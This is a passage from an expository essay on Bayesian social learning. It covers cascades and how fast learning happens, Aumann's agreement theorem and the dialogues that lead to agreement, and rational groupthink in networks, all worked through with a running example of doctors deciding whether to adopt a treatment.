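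How fast the public log-odds grow depends on how common strong signals are. Some distributions bring the growth as close as one likes to proportional to the number of people. With the unbounded scores above, each adoption adds 2 to the odds, so the log-odds grow only like the logarithm of the number of people. If scores follow a normal distribution, with a different mean in each state but the same spread, the log-odds grow like the *square root* of that logarithm. Doubling them means raising the number of people to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. If a doctor relying on her own normally distributed score would be right 70 percent of the time, the long-run formula gives public log-odds of about 3.9 after a thousand doctors and 5.5 after a million. A public register of their scores would bring the log-odds to about 550 after a thousand doctors.

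Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also studied how long it takes until nobody makes another mistake. With normally distributed signals, this time is always finite, but its average is infinite. The average is finite if strong signals are common enough. Learning is slow because of long unbroken runs of the wrong action, not frequent switches between actions. The chance of seeing many switches falls exponentially whatever the signals are.

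Let F(x) be the chance that a person's own signal, taken alone, would put the probability of a state below x. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) proved that the expected total number of wrong choices is finite exactly when the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. When earlier choices put the probability that a treatment works at 1 − x, a doctor rejects it only if her own signal, taken alone, would put that probability below x. It takes roughly 1/F(x) doctors for such a signal to appear. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) considers distributions for which F(x) behaves like x^α near zero. For these, the expected number of wrong choices is finite if α is less than 1 and infinite otherwise.

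The unbounded scores above have α = 1, so they just miss the condition for a finite expected number of mistakes. If the treatment doesn't work, the chance that the first n doctors all adopt it is about 1/(πn), and the sum of these chances over all n is infinite. But the sum grows very slowly. The opening run of wrong adoptions includes an average of about 2.3 of the first thousand doctors and 4.5 of the first million. Later wrong runs also add to the total slowly. By contrast, a cascade with results of precision 0.7 misleads an average of about 155,000 doctors in a million. Learning with an infinite expected number of mistakes can therefore do far less harm than a cascade over any realistic period.

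Learning can also be slow when people choose from a continuum. In a 1993 model by Vives, summarised by Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, people adjust their actions to their own signals but see one another's actions only through noise. The accuracy of the public estimate, A, is the inverse of its variance. When A is large, a person gives her own signal a weight of about 1/A. Noise of constant size hides most of this small adjustment, so her action increases A by an amount proportional to 1/A². Learning never stops and no cascade forms, but A grows only like the cube root of the number of observations, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times as many observations.

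Slow learning and stopped learning can look the same in practice, as Gale pointed out in a 1996 review. A hundred adoptions in a row may be a cascade, a limit cascade or part of a herd that is still learning. If the treatment works, the next doctor will almost certainly adopt it in all three cases. If it doesn't, she will still reject it only about 1 percent of the time with the unbounded scores above. The three cases differ in what people believe and how they would respond to new evidence, but an observer can't learn either from a record of identical choices.

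### More than two states

The state can have more than two values, as when the best dose of a treatment may be low, medium or high. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that requiring unbounded signals is then too strict. Suppose each doctor gets a reading from a normal distribution centred on 1, 2 or 3 when the best dose is low, medium or high respectively. A very high reading makes the high dose almost certain, and a very low reading makes the low dose almost certain. No reading does this for the medium dose, because readings near 2 are also fairly common when one of the other doses is best.

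Society can still learn in this case. In a simulation by Kartik and colleagues, the medium dose is right but starts with a probability of only 0.1, while low has 0.35 and high has 0.55. The readings have a standard deviation of 1.2, so no single reading can raise the probability of medium above about 0.14. With the simulation's payoffs, the first doctor is certain to pick a wrong dose. But if she picks low, a very high reading can convince a later doctor that low is worse than medium. That doctor may choose high, which is also wrong, but the switch gives later doctors evidence. After enough switching between low and high, medium becomes likely enough for someone to choose it, and eventually everyone does.

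Kartik and colleagues call the condition behind this result *excludability*. For every pair of actions, a single person who has ruled out no state must be able to get a signal that makes her as sure as one likes that the first action is better than the second, whatever her prior beliefs. People must be able to rule out any wrong action on their own, but they don't need to be able to find the right one. With two states, excludability is the same as having unbounded signals, but with more states it depends on preferences as well as information. Normally distributed signals satisfy it when the states are ordered and a person's preference between any two actions reverses at most once as the state rises.

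If excludability fails, the starting prior can matter. Chen constructed an example with three states and two actions that fits a treatment with two possible ways of working. In state 1 it works in one way, in state 3 it works in another, and in state 2 it fails. Doctors want to adopt in states 1 and 3 and reject in state 2, with equal stakes. Their scores can be any positive or negative number, with these densities:

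| Score | Works in the first way (1) | Fails (2) | Works in the second way (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s < 0 | ½(−s)e^s | ½e^s | ½e^s |
| s > 0 | ½e^(−s) | ½e^(−s) | ½s·e^(−s) |

A negative score close to zero is strong evidence against state 1, and a positive score close to zero is strong evidence against state 3, but neither helps to distinguish failure from the other working state. A score is never strong evidence against both working states at once. If the public thinks each working state is at least as likely as failure, every doctor adopts whatever her score is, and learning stops.

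Suppose the public starts outside this region, with probabilities of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14 for the three states. The two states in which the treatment works are equally likely, and repeated adoptions raise their probabilities at the same rate. The public belief approaches one third for each state. This is a limit cascade, and everyone adopts the treatment even though it fails with probability 1/3.

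Now suppose the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 start at 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. Repeated adoptions soon make state 1 more likely than failure (state 2), while state 3 remains less likely than failure. From then on, a doctor rejects only after a negative score close to zero, which is equally likely in states 2 and 3. Each adoption therefore leaves the odds between states 2 and 3 unchanged but raises the probability of state 1 relative to both. As adoptions continue, the probability that the treatment works in the first way approaches 1. If it doesn't work that way, a doctor will eventually reject it and end the run.

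Chen proved that society learns the truth from almost every prior outside the region where learning stops at once. The exceptions include exact ties between the two ways of working. In the three-state example, a public announcement can therefore restore learning permanently by moving the belief out of the region where everyone adopts. With two states and finitely many actions, by contrast, the prior doesn't affect whether society learns, as long as both states are possible.

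In this example, changing the densities by a tiny percentage either preserves learning from almost every prior or makes wrong herds possible from every prior, depending on the direction of the change. Chen also found a large class of problems in which the prior doesn't matter. These have finitely many actions, ordered states with a single best action in each, and signals for which higher values always favour higher states. Each action must also be best on an unbroken range of states. Adoption fails this last condition in the treatment example because it is best in states 1 and 3 but not in between.

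### Signals that repeat earlier signals

All these results assume that signals are conditionally independent. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) relaxes this assumption for the simple model with two states, two signals and two actions. Each person's signal has a fixed chance of being a copy of the previous person's, and otherwise comes from a new source. Everyone knows this chance, which measures the *persistence* of the signals. In this model, a herd always forms and may be wrong.

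Awaya and Krishna found that as persistence increases, the probability of a wrong herd repeatedly rises and then suddenly drops. In some cases a little persistence is better than none, even though more persistence means more copying, and total copying would leave everyone with the same single signal.

The doctors' example shows why. Suppose half of all results are copies of the previous doctor's. After one good result, the next is also good with probability 0.85 if the treatment works and 0.65 if it doesn't. A second good result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 1.31, instead of the 7/3 for an independent result. A result that differs from the previous one can't be a copy, so it has its full weight. If Ann rejects and Bob adopts, the odds are even, and four more doctors have to adopt before the next one ignores her own bad result. With independent results, only two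 more have to adopt.

As persistence increases, each repeated result becomes weaker evidence, so a cascade that starts after a given number of adoptions is more likely to be wrong. Eventually that many adoptions are no longer enough to make a doctor ignore her own result. One more doctor then reveals what she found, and the cascade starts on stronger evidence. In the doctors' example, this happens when about 48 percent of results are copies. The number of further adoptions needed rises from three to four, and the public belief at the start of the cascade rises from 0.70 to about 0.76.

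Persistent signals also make people's choices more varied before a herd forms, because people rely on their own information for longer. Awaya and Krishna proved that any finite sequence of choices is consistent with rational behaviour for some degree of persistence. Someone who rejects a treatment after ten colleagues in a row have adopted it therefore need not be irrational or unusually well informed. She may have recognised that her colleagues' evidence came from only a few sources.

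## Agreement that leaves information unshared

In the models so far, each doctor chooses once and the others see only her choice. Two doctors who can talk should do better, since they can tell each other their exact probabilities and keep updating them until neither changes hers. If they reason correctly from the same prior and there are finitely many possible states, they will always end up agreeing. But the probability they agree on may leave out most of what they know.

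### Aumann's theorem

Suppose a patient has one of nine equally common conditions, numbered 1 to 9, and a treatment works only for conditions 3 and 4. Two doctors, Ann and Bob, see different test results. Ann sees a blood test that shows which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the condition. Bob sees a scan that shows which of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each doctor knows how the other's test works but not its result. The patient has condition 1. Ann knows only that the condition is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the treatment a 1/3 chance of working. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives the treatment a 1/2 chance.

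Economists call such a division of the states into groups a person's *information partition*. The two partitions together determine what is common knowledge. Ann thinks the patient might have condition 3. If the condition were 3, Bob would think 4 possible. If it were 4, Ann would think 5 possible, and the chain continues through 8 to 9. So although both doctors know that the patient does not have condition 9, this is not common knowledge. Following such chains until they reach no new states gives the smallest set of states that is common knowledge, which here contains all nine.

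By Aumann's theorem, if two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for some event, then those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence.

The proof starts with the smallest common-knowledge set, S. It consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, because a chain that enters one of her groups reaches every state in it. If Ann's probability is common knowledge, it must be the same number, a, in each of those groups, so the event has probability a in S as a whole. But S also consists of whole groups from Bob's partition, so by the same reasoning the event has Bob's probability, b, in S. Since a and b are both the probability of the same event in S, a = b.

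Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely states. Ann can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, Bob can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}, and both are judging the probability of the event {1, 4}. In state 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's probability because it is 1/3 in both states she thinks possible, and Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in every state. But Bob thinks the state may be 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his probability, so it is not common knowledge and they can go on disagreeing.

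### How talking produces agreement

Aumann's theorem rules out one way for a conversation to end, but it doesn't describe how the conversation proceeds. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process in which two people take turns stating their current probabilities. After each statement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have given a different number.

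With the nine conditions, the conversation runs as follows.

| Statement | Conditions it rules out | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ann's second answer changes Bob's mind, even though it is the same as her first. If the patient had condition 4, her blood test would have narrowed the possibilities to conditions 4, 5 and 6, and her first answer would still have been 1/3. Bob's answer of 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would have become certain that the treatment works. Because she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out condition 4, which leaves him with three conditions, one of which the treatment works for.

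Neither doctor's belief changes during the first three statements, but each statement shrinks the set of conditions commonly known to be possible. By the end, the doctors have also reached their pooled belief. The test and the scan together would have shown that the condition was 1, 2 or 3, which gives the same 1/3.

The process must end if there are finitely many states. A statement that conveys anything new splits at least one group in the listener's partition, and groups never merge again because neither person forgets. Once no statement can split a group, both people's probabilities are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. But for any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

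An outsider with only a transcript can therefore conclude very little from it. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The one restriction is that if either announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one example, two speakers take turns announcing 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. They appear to agree from the start, but each repetition of 1/4 rules out states in which the speaker would have become certain, and after four such statements they have ruled out enough to move to 3/4. A conversation has finished only when the probabilities are common knowledge, which matching announcements don't guarantee.

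### Agreement with nothing pooled

The earlier example of two people who each see one coin toss has a medical version. Suppose a transplant works only if the donor and the patient differ in a certain marker, which each person has an independent 50% chance of carrying. Two doctors, Ann and Bob, need to know whether the donor and the patient differ, but Ann has tested only the patient and Bob only the donor, so each has seen the equivalent of one coin toss.

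Whichever result Ann has, the transplant works only if the donor's result is the opposite, which has probability 1/2. She says 1/2, and so does Bob. As with the coins, they would repeat the same number forever, although their two results together show whether the transplant will work.

The conversation stalls because Ann would say 1/2 whatever her result was. Bob can predict her statement, so hearing it doesn't let him rule out any states. In general, people learn nothing from a statement they can already predict from common knowledge. Likewise, when Carol adopts after two adoptions in the cascade, others learn nothing from her choice, because anyone who has seen the first two choices can predict hers. The transplant case is more troubling in one way, because Ann and Bob state their exact beliefs, which in most settings reveal far more than a yes-or-no choice.

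Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, worked out when two people with a common prior can have common knowledge that they assign the same probability to an event. There must be a finite set of states in which it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event has happened, and this must remain true if someone publicly announces that the state is in that set. In the transplant case, all four combinations of results form such a set.

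Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued in 1982 that this kind of failure is rare. If one picks the prior probabilities at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 a single exchange brings both people to their pooled belief. For example, suppose that 51 percent of people carry the marker. Ann gives the transplant a 0.49 chance of working if the patient carries it and a 0.51 chance if not. Bob can infer her result from her number, so he immediately knows the answer. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with dice. Two people who each roll a fair die and ask whether they rolled the same number are stuck at 1/6, but if every face has a slightly different probability, the second person can infer the first person's roll from her exact answer.

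This defence relies on people reporting their beliefs very precisely. A doctor who rounds to the nearest tenth would say 0.5 in either case, and Bob would learn nothing. People rarely distinguish 0.49 from 0.51, and might dismiss such a small difference as noise if they heard it. The exact two-bit case is a coincidence, but evidence that is nearly worthless alone and valuable in combination may be fairly common.

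### When agreement does pool information

The doctors who each have one result of precision 0.7 can reach their pooled belief by exchanging exact probabilities. Mossel and Tamuz proved more generally that when a question has two possible answers and signals are conditionally independent, any group that agrees on exact beliefs has reached its pooled belief, however it came to agree.

Suppose everyone has settled on a probability B. Each doctor's own result contributes some amount to the total log-odds. Ann knows her own contribution and still believes B, so among all the cases in which the group settles on B, her contribution doesn't help predict the pooled belief, which means the two are uncorrelated. The same is true of every other doctor's contribution, and therefore of the sum of the contributions. But when signals are conditionally independent, the pooled belief rises whenever that sum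 rises. The sum can be uncorrelated with something that always rises with it only if the sum doesn't vary. So for any B there is only one possible sum, and B already reflects it.

This proof does not apply to the two-bit case because the signals are not conditionally independent. If the transplant works and the patient carries the marker, the donor does not carry it.

Overlapping evidence can also break the link between agreement and pooling. The LessWrong review gives an example with coin tosses that carries over to the original treatment question. Suppose two clinics have each published one result of precision 0.7. Ann and Bob each read one of the two reports, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other read. Both reports are good. Ann says 0.7, and Bob infers that she read a good report. There is an even chance beforehand that it was the same one he read, so he calculates

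(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.753

Ann makes the same calculation when she hears his number, so both move from 0.7 to 0.753 and agree on that from then on. Naming the clinics would move them to 0.7 if they had read the same report, or to 0.845 if they had read different ones. Exchanging probabilities never reveals whether they read the same report, because each would say 0.753 whichever one they had read, so they stop talking before they have learned everything they jointly know.

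Agreeing on what to do is a weaker condition than agreeing on exact beliefs. Mossel and Tamuz describe a "Senate" of a hundred people whose majority decision everyone else sees. Each person outside it has only one private signal, which is too weak to outweigh the decision, so everybody follows it. A panel of three doctors who announce their majority view is in the same position as Ann when she had three results. Its recommendation is right with probability 0.784 and outweighs any one doctor's own result. The whole profession therefore agrees with the panel and is wrong 21.6 percent of the time, regardless of the profession's size.

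This could not happen in a large group with unbounded signals. Mossel and Tamuz proved that if everyone agrees on an action and signals are conditionally independent, identically distributed and unbounded, the probability that the action is right approaches 1 as the group grows. A large group would almost certainly include some people with overwhelming evidence of their own against a wrong action, and they would not have agreed on it.

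They also found that a large group can do well with bounded signals if people choose repeatedly and watch one another. Their theorem covers connected networks in which, if Ann sees Bob's choices, he also sees hers. In each period, everyone takes the action that looks best at the time. Everyone eventually takes the same action, and the chance that it is wrong falls towards zero as the network grows. The theorem requires signals that vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero, and therefore doesn't cover the doctors' two-valued results. Still, it shows that much of the harm in a cascade comes from having people choose once, in order. The first doctors in a line never see what later ones do and can't revise their choices, and the Senate likewise decides without hearing from anyone else.

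**Signals with diminishing returns.** Mossel and Tamuz's theorem on beliefs needs exact agreement and an independence condition that real evidence rarely meets. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a different condition under which approximate agreement is enough. Two signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. A signal's worth here is how much it reduces the expected squared error of a person's estimate. For a yes-or-no question, someone who assigns probability b to yes has an expected squared error of b(1 − b).

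| Evidence known | Expected squared error, two results of precision 0.7 | Expected squared error, two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One signal | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Both signals | 0.181 | 0 |

For the doctors with independent results, the first result reduces the error by 0.04 and the second by 0.029, so the results are substitutes. The first of the two bits doesn't reduce the error at all, but the second reduces it by 0.25, because together they determine the answer. The bits are therefore complements, and they fail the test as badly as possible.

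As a conversation narrows down what each person's signal could be, signals that began as substitutes may stop being substitutes. Frongillo and colleagues therefore require diminishing returns to hold within every *rectangle*, meaning every combination of a set of signals Ann might have with a set Bob might have. In the example of the two clinic reports, before anyone speaks, learning what Ann read is worth less to someone who already knows what Bob read. The conversation stops after both doctors have revealed that their reports were good, when the only thing left to learn is which clinic each report came from. This remaining evidence is complementary, because Ann's clinic alone is worth nothing, but learning it reduces the expected squared error by about 0.005 for someone who knows Bob's clinic.

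If the substitutes condition holds in every rectangle, two people whose estimates are close together must also be close to their pooled belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove this by dividing the range of Ann's possible estimates into intervals. If she and Bob nearly agree, Bob can usually guess which interval contains her estimate, so being told the interval would teach him little. Under the substitutes condition, knowing the interval would bring him close to the pooled belief. Since he would learn little from it, he must already be close.

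The result extends to a broad family of ways to measure disagreement, which is useful for small probabilities. If one expert gives a catastrophe a chance of one in ten billion and another gives it one in a hundred, the squared difference is tiny, but few people would say the experts agree.

### How much talk agreement takes

A process that ends after finitely many steps could still outlast the people taking part. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected this to explain why honest, rational people still disagree, and found that it does not. Suppose two people with a common prior want their probabilities to be within ε of each other, with a chance of at most δ that they are further apart. If they take turns to state their probabilities, they need at most

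1 / (δε²)

messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. To come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most a thousand.

The proof tracks the average square of each person's probability over all the states that were possible at the start. This average measures how informed the person is. If yes and no are equally likely, somebody who knows nothing always says 1/2, so their average square is 1/4. Somebody who knows the answer says 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which gives 1/2. When Ann states her probability, Bob can use all the information it conveys, and his average square then exceeds hers by exactly the average squared gap between their numbers. As long as they are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is more than δε², so each message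 raises the larger average square by at least that amount. The average square cannot exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

Exact probabilities can have endless decimals, so Aaronson also considered much shorter messages. Each speaker says only whether her probability is well above, well below or close to that of Charlie, who hears the conversation but has no evidence of his own. The number of messages needed still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. The proof therefore guarantees agreement within 0.25 with probability 0.75 after at most about 200,000 messages. A group of N people who talk only to their neighbours can also agree, after a number of messages proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of links separating any two of them.

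Working out what each message should say is harder than sending it. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate the exchange so well that an observer could hardly tell the difference, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When δ and ε are both 0.25, that expression equals 262,144. Aaronson accepted that the procedure was impractical, although its running time, like the number of messages, doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

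These bounds apply only to agreement. In the transplant case, Ann and Bob meet the strictest standard of agreement before either has spoken. The chance that two people will agree is also calculated from their shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong, they may be much less likely to agree than they expect.

### Priors, honesty and common knowledge

Educated people who respect one another disagree all the time, so at least one of Aumann's premises must often be false. Many critics blame the common prior. Aumann took that premise from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann granted that lasting disagreement might count against this view. But he pointed out that people who admire each other's judgement can still suspect each other of systematic bias.

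Aaronson presents another reply, due to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, perhaps their teachers or their friends. Before that influence they had the same prior, so what looks like a difference in priors is a difference in experience. Taken to its limit, the argument leaves only differences present at conception. A person who knows that other genes would have given her the opposite opinion then needs some reason to trust the genes she got. This argument is about what people ought to believe, and it gives no reason to think that people actually trace their opinions back this way and correct for the accidents they find.

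Different priors also hinder agreement more than learning. Suppose Ann starts at 0.5 and Bob at 0.2, and both know this. Bob can still work out Ann's result from her stated probability, because he knows her prior. After they have shared ten more good results than bad ones, she is at 0.9998 and he is at 0.9992. Their log-odds will always differ by 1.39, so they never quite agree. But they have pooled all their information, unlike in the transplant case, where they agree perfectly without having pooled any.

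It is harder to do without Aumann's assumption that the two people honestly tell each other their probabilities and trust what they hear. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, considers someone who thinks that almost everyone else is irrational or dishonest and therefore ignores any opinion that differs from her own. He argues that even she should regard the theorem as an ideal. The ideal is demanding because, among honest Bayesians with a common prior, a friend's opinion alone summarises everything the friend knows, so learning that the friend disagrees should be as disturbing as finding a contradiction in one's own thinking.

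The theory also implies that a rational speaker always expects the listener's next opinion to equal her own on average, for the same reason that public belief is a martingale. She therefore cannot predict whether his opinion will be higher or lower than hers. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90 percent. She should expect his next answer to average 90 percent, but in an ordinary argument she would be pleased if he went up to 15 percent. People who can predict that their opponents will barely move are not following the process that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described.

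Common knowledge is the most demanding premise, since people tend to lose track after three or four levels of "she knows that he knows". Uncertainty of even a few milliseconds about when a message arrives can prevent common knowledge from arising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker substitutes, such as approximate common knowledge, for cases where the strict kind seems impossible. The Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* argues against the importance of common knowledge in explaining social behaviour. Aaronson's bounds partly avoid the difficulty because they require only that two probabilities be close, not that this be common knowledge. They still assume that each person knows how the other's evidence depends on the state. Aumann held that this assumption does not make the model less general, since a full description of a state includes what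 each person would learn in it.

That reply works mathematically, but a real listener would have to work out a great deal. The LessWrong review points out that someone who hears "70 percent" often has no idea what evidence would lead a person to say it. Two doctors who meet halfway between their numbers may think they have followed Aumann's procedure when they have only compromised. To learn from the other's probability, each would need to know which tests the other could have run and what each result would have meant. If they have time to explain all that, they could show each other the results instead.

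## Groups that receive new data after they agree

When two people discuss a fixed stock of evidence, they stop learning from each other once their probabilities are common knowledge. But most groups keep receiving data after they agree, so their members can still learn from each other. For example, doctors who have all rejected a treatment still see new patients, and if Ann's new results change what she does, Bob can learn from her again.

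To test the claim, suppose the doctors now all decide at the same time every month, instead of once each in a line. Each month, every doctor gets a new result of precision 0.7, chooses whether to prescribe the treatment according to which option looks better to her, and then sees what all the others chose. Her results come from a small trial that continues whatever she prescribes, so she has no reason to prescribe the treatment just to learn about it.

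### How fast a group learns

Nobody stays wrong forever in this setting, because a doctor who ignored her colleagues would still learn the truth from her own growing set of results. What matters is how long it takes. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Groupthink*, measure this by the *learning rate* r, which they define by

probability of a mistake at time t ≈ e^(−rt)

For one doctor alone with results of precision p, the rate is −ln(2√(p(1 − p))), or about 0.087 when p = 0.7. Her chance of a mistake eventually falls by about 8 percent a month. If n doctors enter their results in a public register, each has n new results a month and learns n times as fast. With a hundred doctors, each doctor's chance of a mistake eventually falls by a factor of about 6,000 a month.

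The rate doesn't depend on the prior or on how serious a mistake is. Whether signals are bounded also makes little difference, since many weak results add up to strong evidence. But the rate describes only the long run and may be a poor guide to the first few months.

### Rational groupthink

Suppose there are five doctors and the treatment works, but four of them get bad results in the first month. Those four reject the treatment and the fifth adopts it, so everyone can tell that there were three more bad results than good ones. In month 2, a doctor with a new good result still counts two more bad results than good ones, so all five reject. In month 3, even a doctor with two new good results would count one more bad result than good ones, so all five reject again. Anyone could have predicted these choices, so the doctors learn nothing from them, although they have received ten new results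 between them.

In month 4, a doctor whose last three results were all good has equal numbers of good and bad results in her count, so she follows her latest result and adopts. This happens with probability 0.343 if the treatment works and 0.027 if it doesn't. If the treatment works, at least one of the five doctors will probably adopt, but there is a 12 percent chance that nobody does. If nobody adopts, each doctor takes her four colleagues' choices as further evidence against the treatment, worth nearly two more bad results. No doctor can then collect enough good results to adopt before month 8.

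Harel and colleagues use the term *rational groupthink* for this kind of episode, in which all the agents take the wrong action for a long time even though each one's private signals favour the right one. They proved that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every agent's own signals will almost certainly come to strongly favour the right action. This can't happen to a doctor working alone, who makes a mistake only when her own results mislead her. It is also more extreme than a wrong cascade in a line, where each doctor has a single result and 30 percent of those results point the wrong way.

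The consensus lasts because colleagues' agreement keeps adding to the evidence for it. A doctor breaks away only when her own results outweigh that evidence. If she needed overwhelming results to break away, her colleagues would too, and she would learn very little from their continued agreement. If she needed only results slightly against the consensus, their agreement would be strong evidence, and such results wouldn't outweigh it. Harel and colleagues calculated how strong the contrary results must be for these two effects to balance in the long run. The table applies their formulas to the doctors' results and gives learning rates as multiples of the rate for one doctor alone.

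| Number of doctors | Rate with a public register | Upper limit on the rate when doctors see only choices | Share of good results a doctor needs to break a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 61% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 66.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 69% |

If the treatment works, about 70 percent of each doctor's results will eventually be good, so a wrong rejection always ends. But a hundred doctors can all keep rejecting the treatment while each has about 66 percent good results, enough to make a doctor working alone practically certain that it works. The chance that all hundred have been wrong in every month so far falls by only about 25 percent a month. Any one doctor's chance of being wrong must be at least as high as the chance that all of them have been wrong every month, which gives the lower limits in the third column.

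As the number of doctors grows, the limit approaches 3.9 and never exceeds it. With normally distributed signals, the corresponding figure is 4. A group of any size therefore learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals, and a group of n people passes on at most 4/n of its information.

Harel and colleagues also checked whether the problem appears early. They divided a fixed amount of information among more and more people, so that everyone's signals from one period, combined, would be as informative as a single signal that is right 84 percent of the time. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will follow the first period's majority from the second period on, for any fixed number of periods. In a very large group, that majority is right about 79 percent of the time. After nine periods, people who saw only each other's choices would still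 be right about 79 percent of the time, while people who shared their signals would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

### Larger networks and more patient people

These calculations assume that everyone sees everyone else and cares only about the current month. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, dropped both assumptions. They require only that the network be *strongly connected*, which means that a chain of observation leads from each person to every other. Their argument supposes that people learn very fast and derives a contradiction:

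1. If Bob sees Ann's choices, he can always copy what she did last month, so in the long run he learns at least as fast as she does. The same is true along every link of the network, and the links connect everyone in both directions, so all of them learn at the same rate.
2. Suppose this rate is very high. Ann's choices are then almost never wrong, and an outsider who saw only those choices could be almost never wrong too. The evidence in people's visible choices must therefore grow at least as fast as the common rate.
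3. Each person's own signals can add only a limited amount of evidence per month. If the visible evidence grows faster than this, there comes a time when nobody's own signals can change her choice.
4. From then on, people's choices depend only on earlier choices and carry no new information. The visible evidence stops growing, which contradicts step 2.

The common rate therefore can't exceed a limit that depends only on the signals. Huang and colleagues put this limit at twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest possible signal. For two-valued signals of precision 0.9, the limit is 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4. One person alone learns at a rate of 0.51, so no network can learn more than ten times as fast as one person. A thousand people who shared their signals would learn a thousand times as fast as one person, so they lose at least 99 percent of their information when they see only one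 another's choices.

The argument resembles the one for cascades, in which strong public evidence makes people ignore their own signals. This stops learning in a cascade, but here it limits how fast people learn. If people's visible choices became too informative, everyone would ignore their own signals and their choices would add no new information, so visible choices can never become that informative. Vives reached a similar conclusion for people who see one another's actions through noise.

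The limit holds even when people are patient. A patient doctor might prescribe what looks like the worse option for a month because her colleagues' reactions would teach her something. But as she becomes surer of the answer, she would lose more by doing this than she could hope to gain. Huang and colleagues showed that everyone eventually chooses what looks best at the time.

They also calculated what happens in the first ten periods when people stand in a long line and each sees only the people on either side. Checking every combination of signals would have meant about 10^30 cases, so they used an algorithm that exploits the shape of the line. For the signal precisions they tried, from 0.6 to 0.9, people did worse in these periods than a group of five who shared their signals.

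If the network is not strongly connected, some people may learn faster than the limit. Suppose a thousand doctors each see only their own results, and a coordinator sees all their choices. The coordinator has a thousand independent sources and learns at a rate that grows with the number of doctors, but the doctors learn no faster than they would alone. Huang and colleagues proved that in any finite network, at least one person learns no faster than the limit.

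### Why cooperation helps only a little

When doctors decide one after another, once each, much of the loss comes from self-interest. If enough of them followed their own results for the benefit of later doctors, the chance of error would fall towards zero. One might expect a similar sacrifice to solve the problem here.

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, shows that it doesn't. Imagine a planner who can tell every doctor exactly what to do after every possible history. The planner wants even the slowest learner to learn quickly. Whatever the instructions and however large the group, the slowest learner's rate can't exceed the average evidence in one signal. For two-valued signals of precision p, this is

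(2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0.34 for the doctors, or 3.9 times the rate for one doctor alone. Four doctors with a shared register would therefore outperform the slowest learner in a group of any size that the planner could organise. At a precision of 0.9 the limit is 3.4 times one person's rate, much lower than the factor of ten that follows from the argument of Huang and colleagues.

To see why, suppose that everyone has been rejecting the treatment for a long time. If it works, about 70 percent of each doctor's results are good. At least one doctor must be willing to adopt it after seeing such results, or the profession might reject it forever. But a useless treatment will occasionally produce the same results by chance, with a probability that falls at a rate of 0.34. A doctor who is willing to adopt after such results will therefore sometimes adopt a useless treatment, and the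 probability of this mistake can't fall faster than that rate. If all the doctors were more cautious, they would adopt useless treatments less often, but they might never discover that a treatment works.

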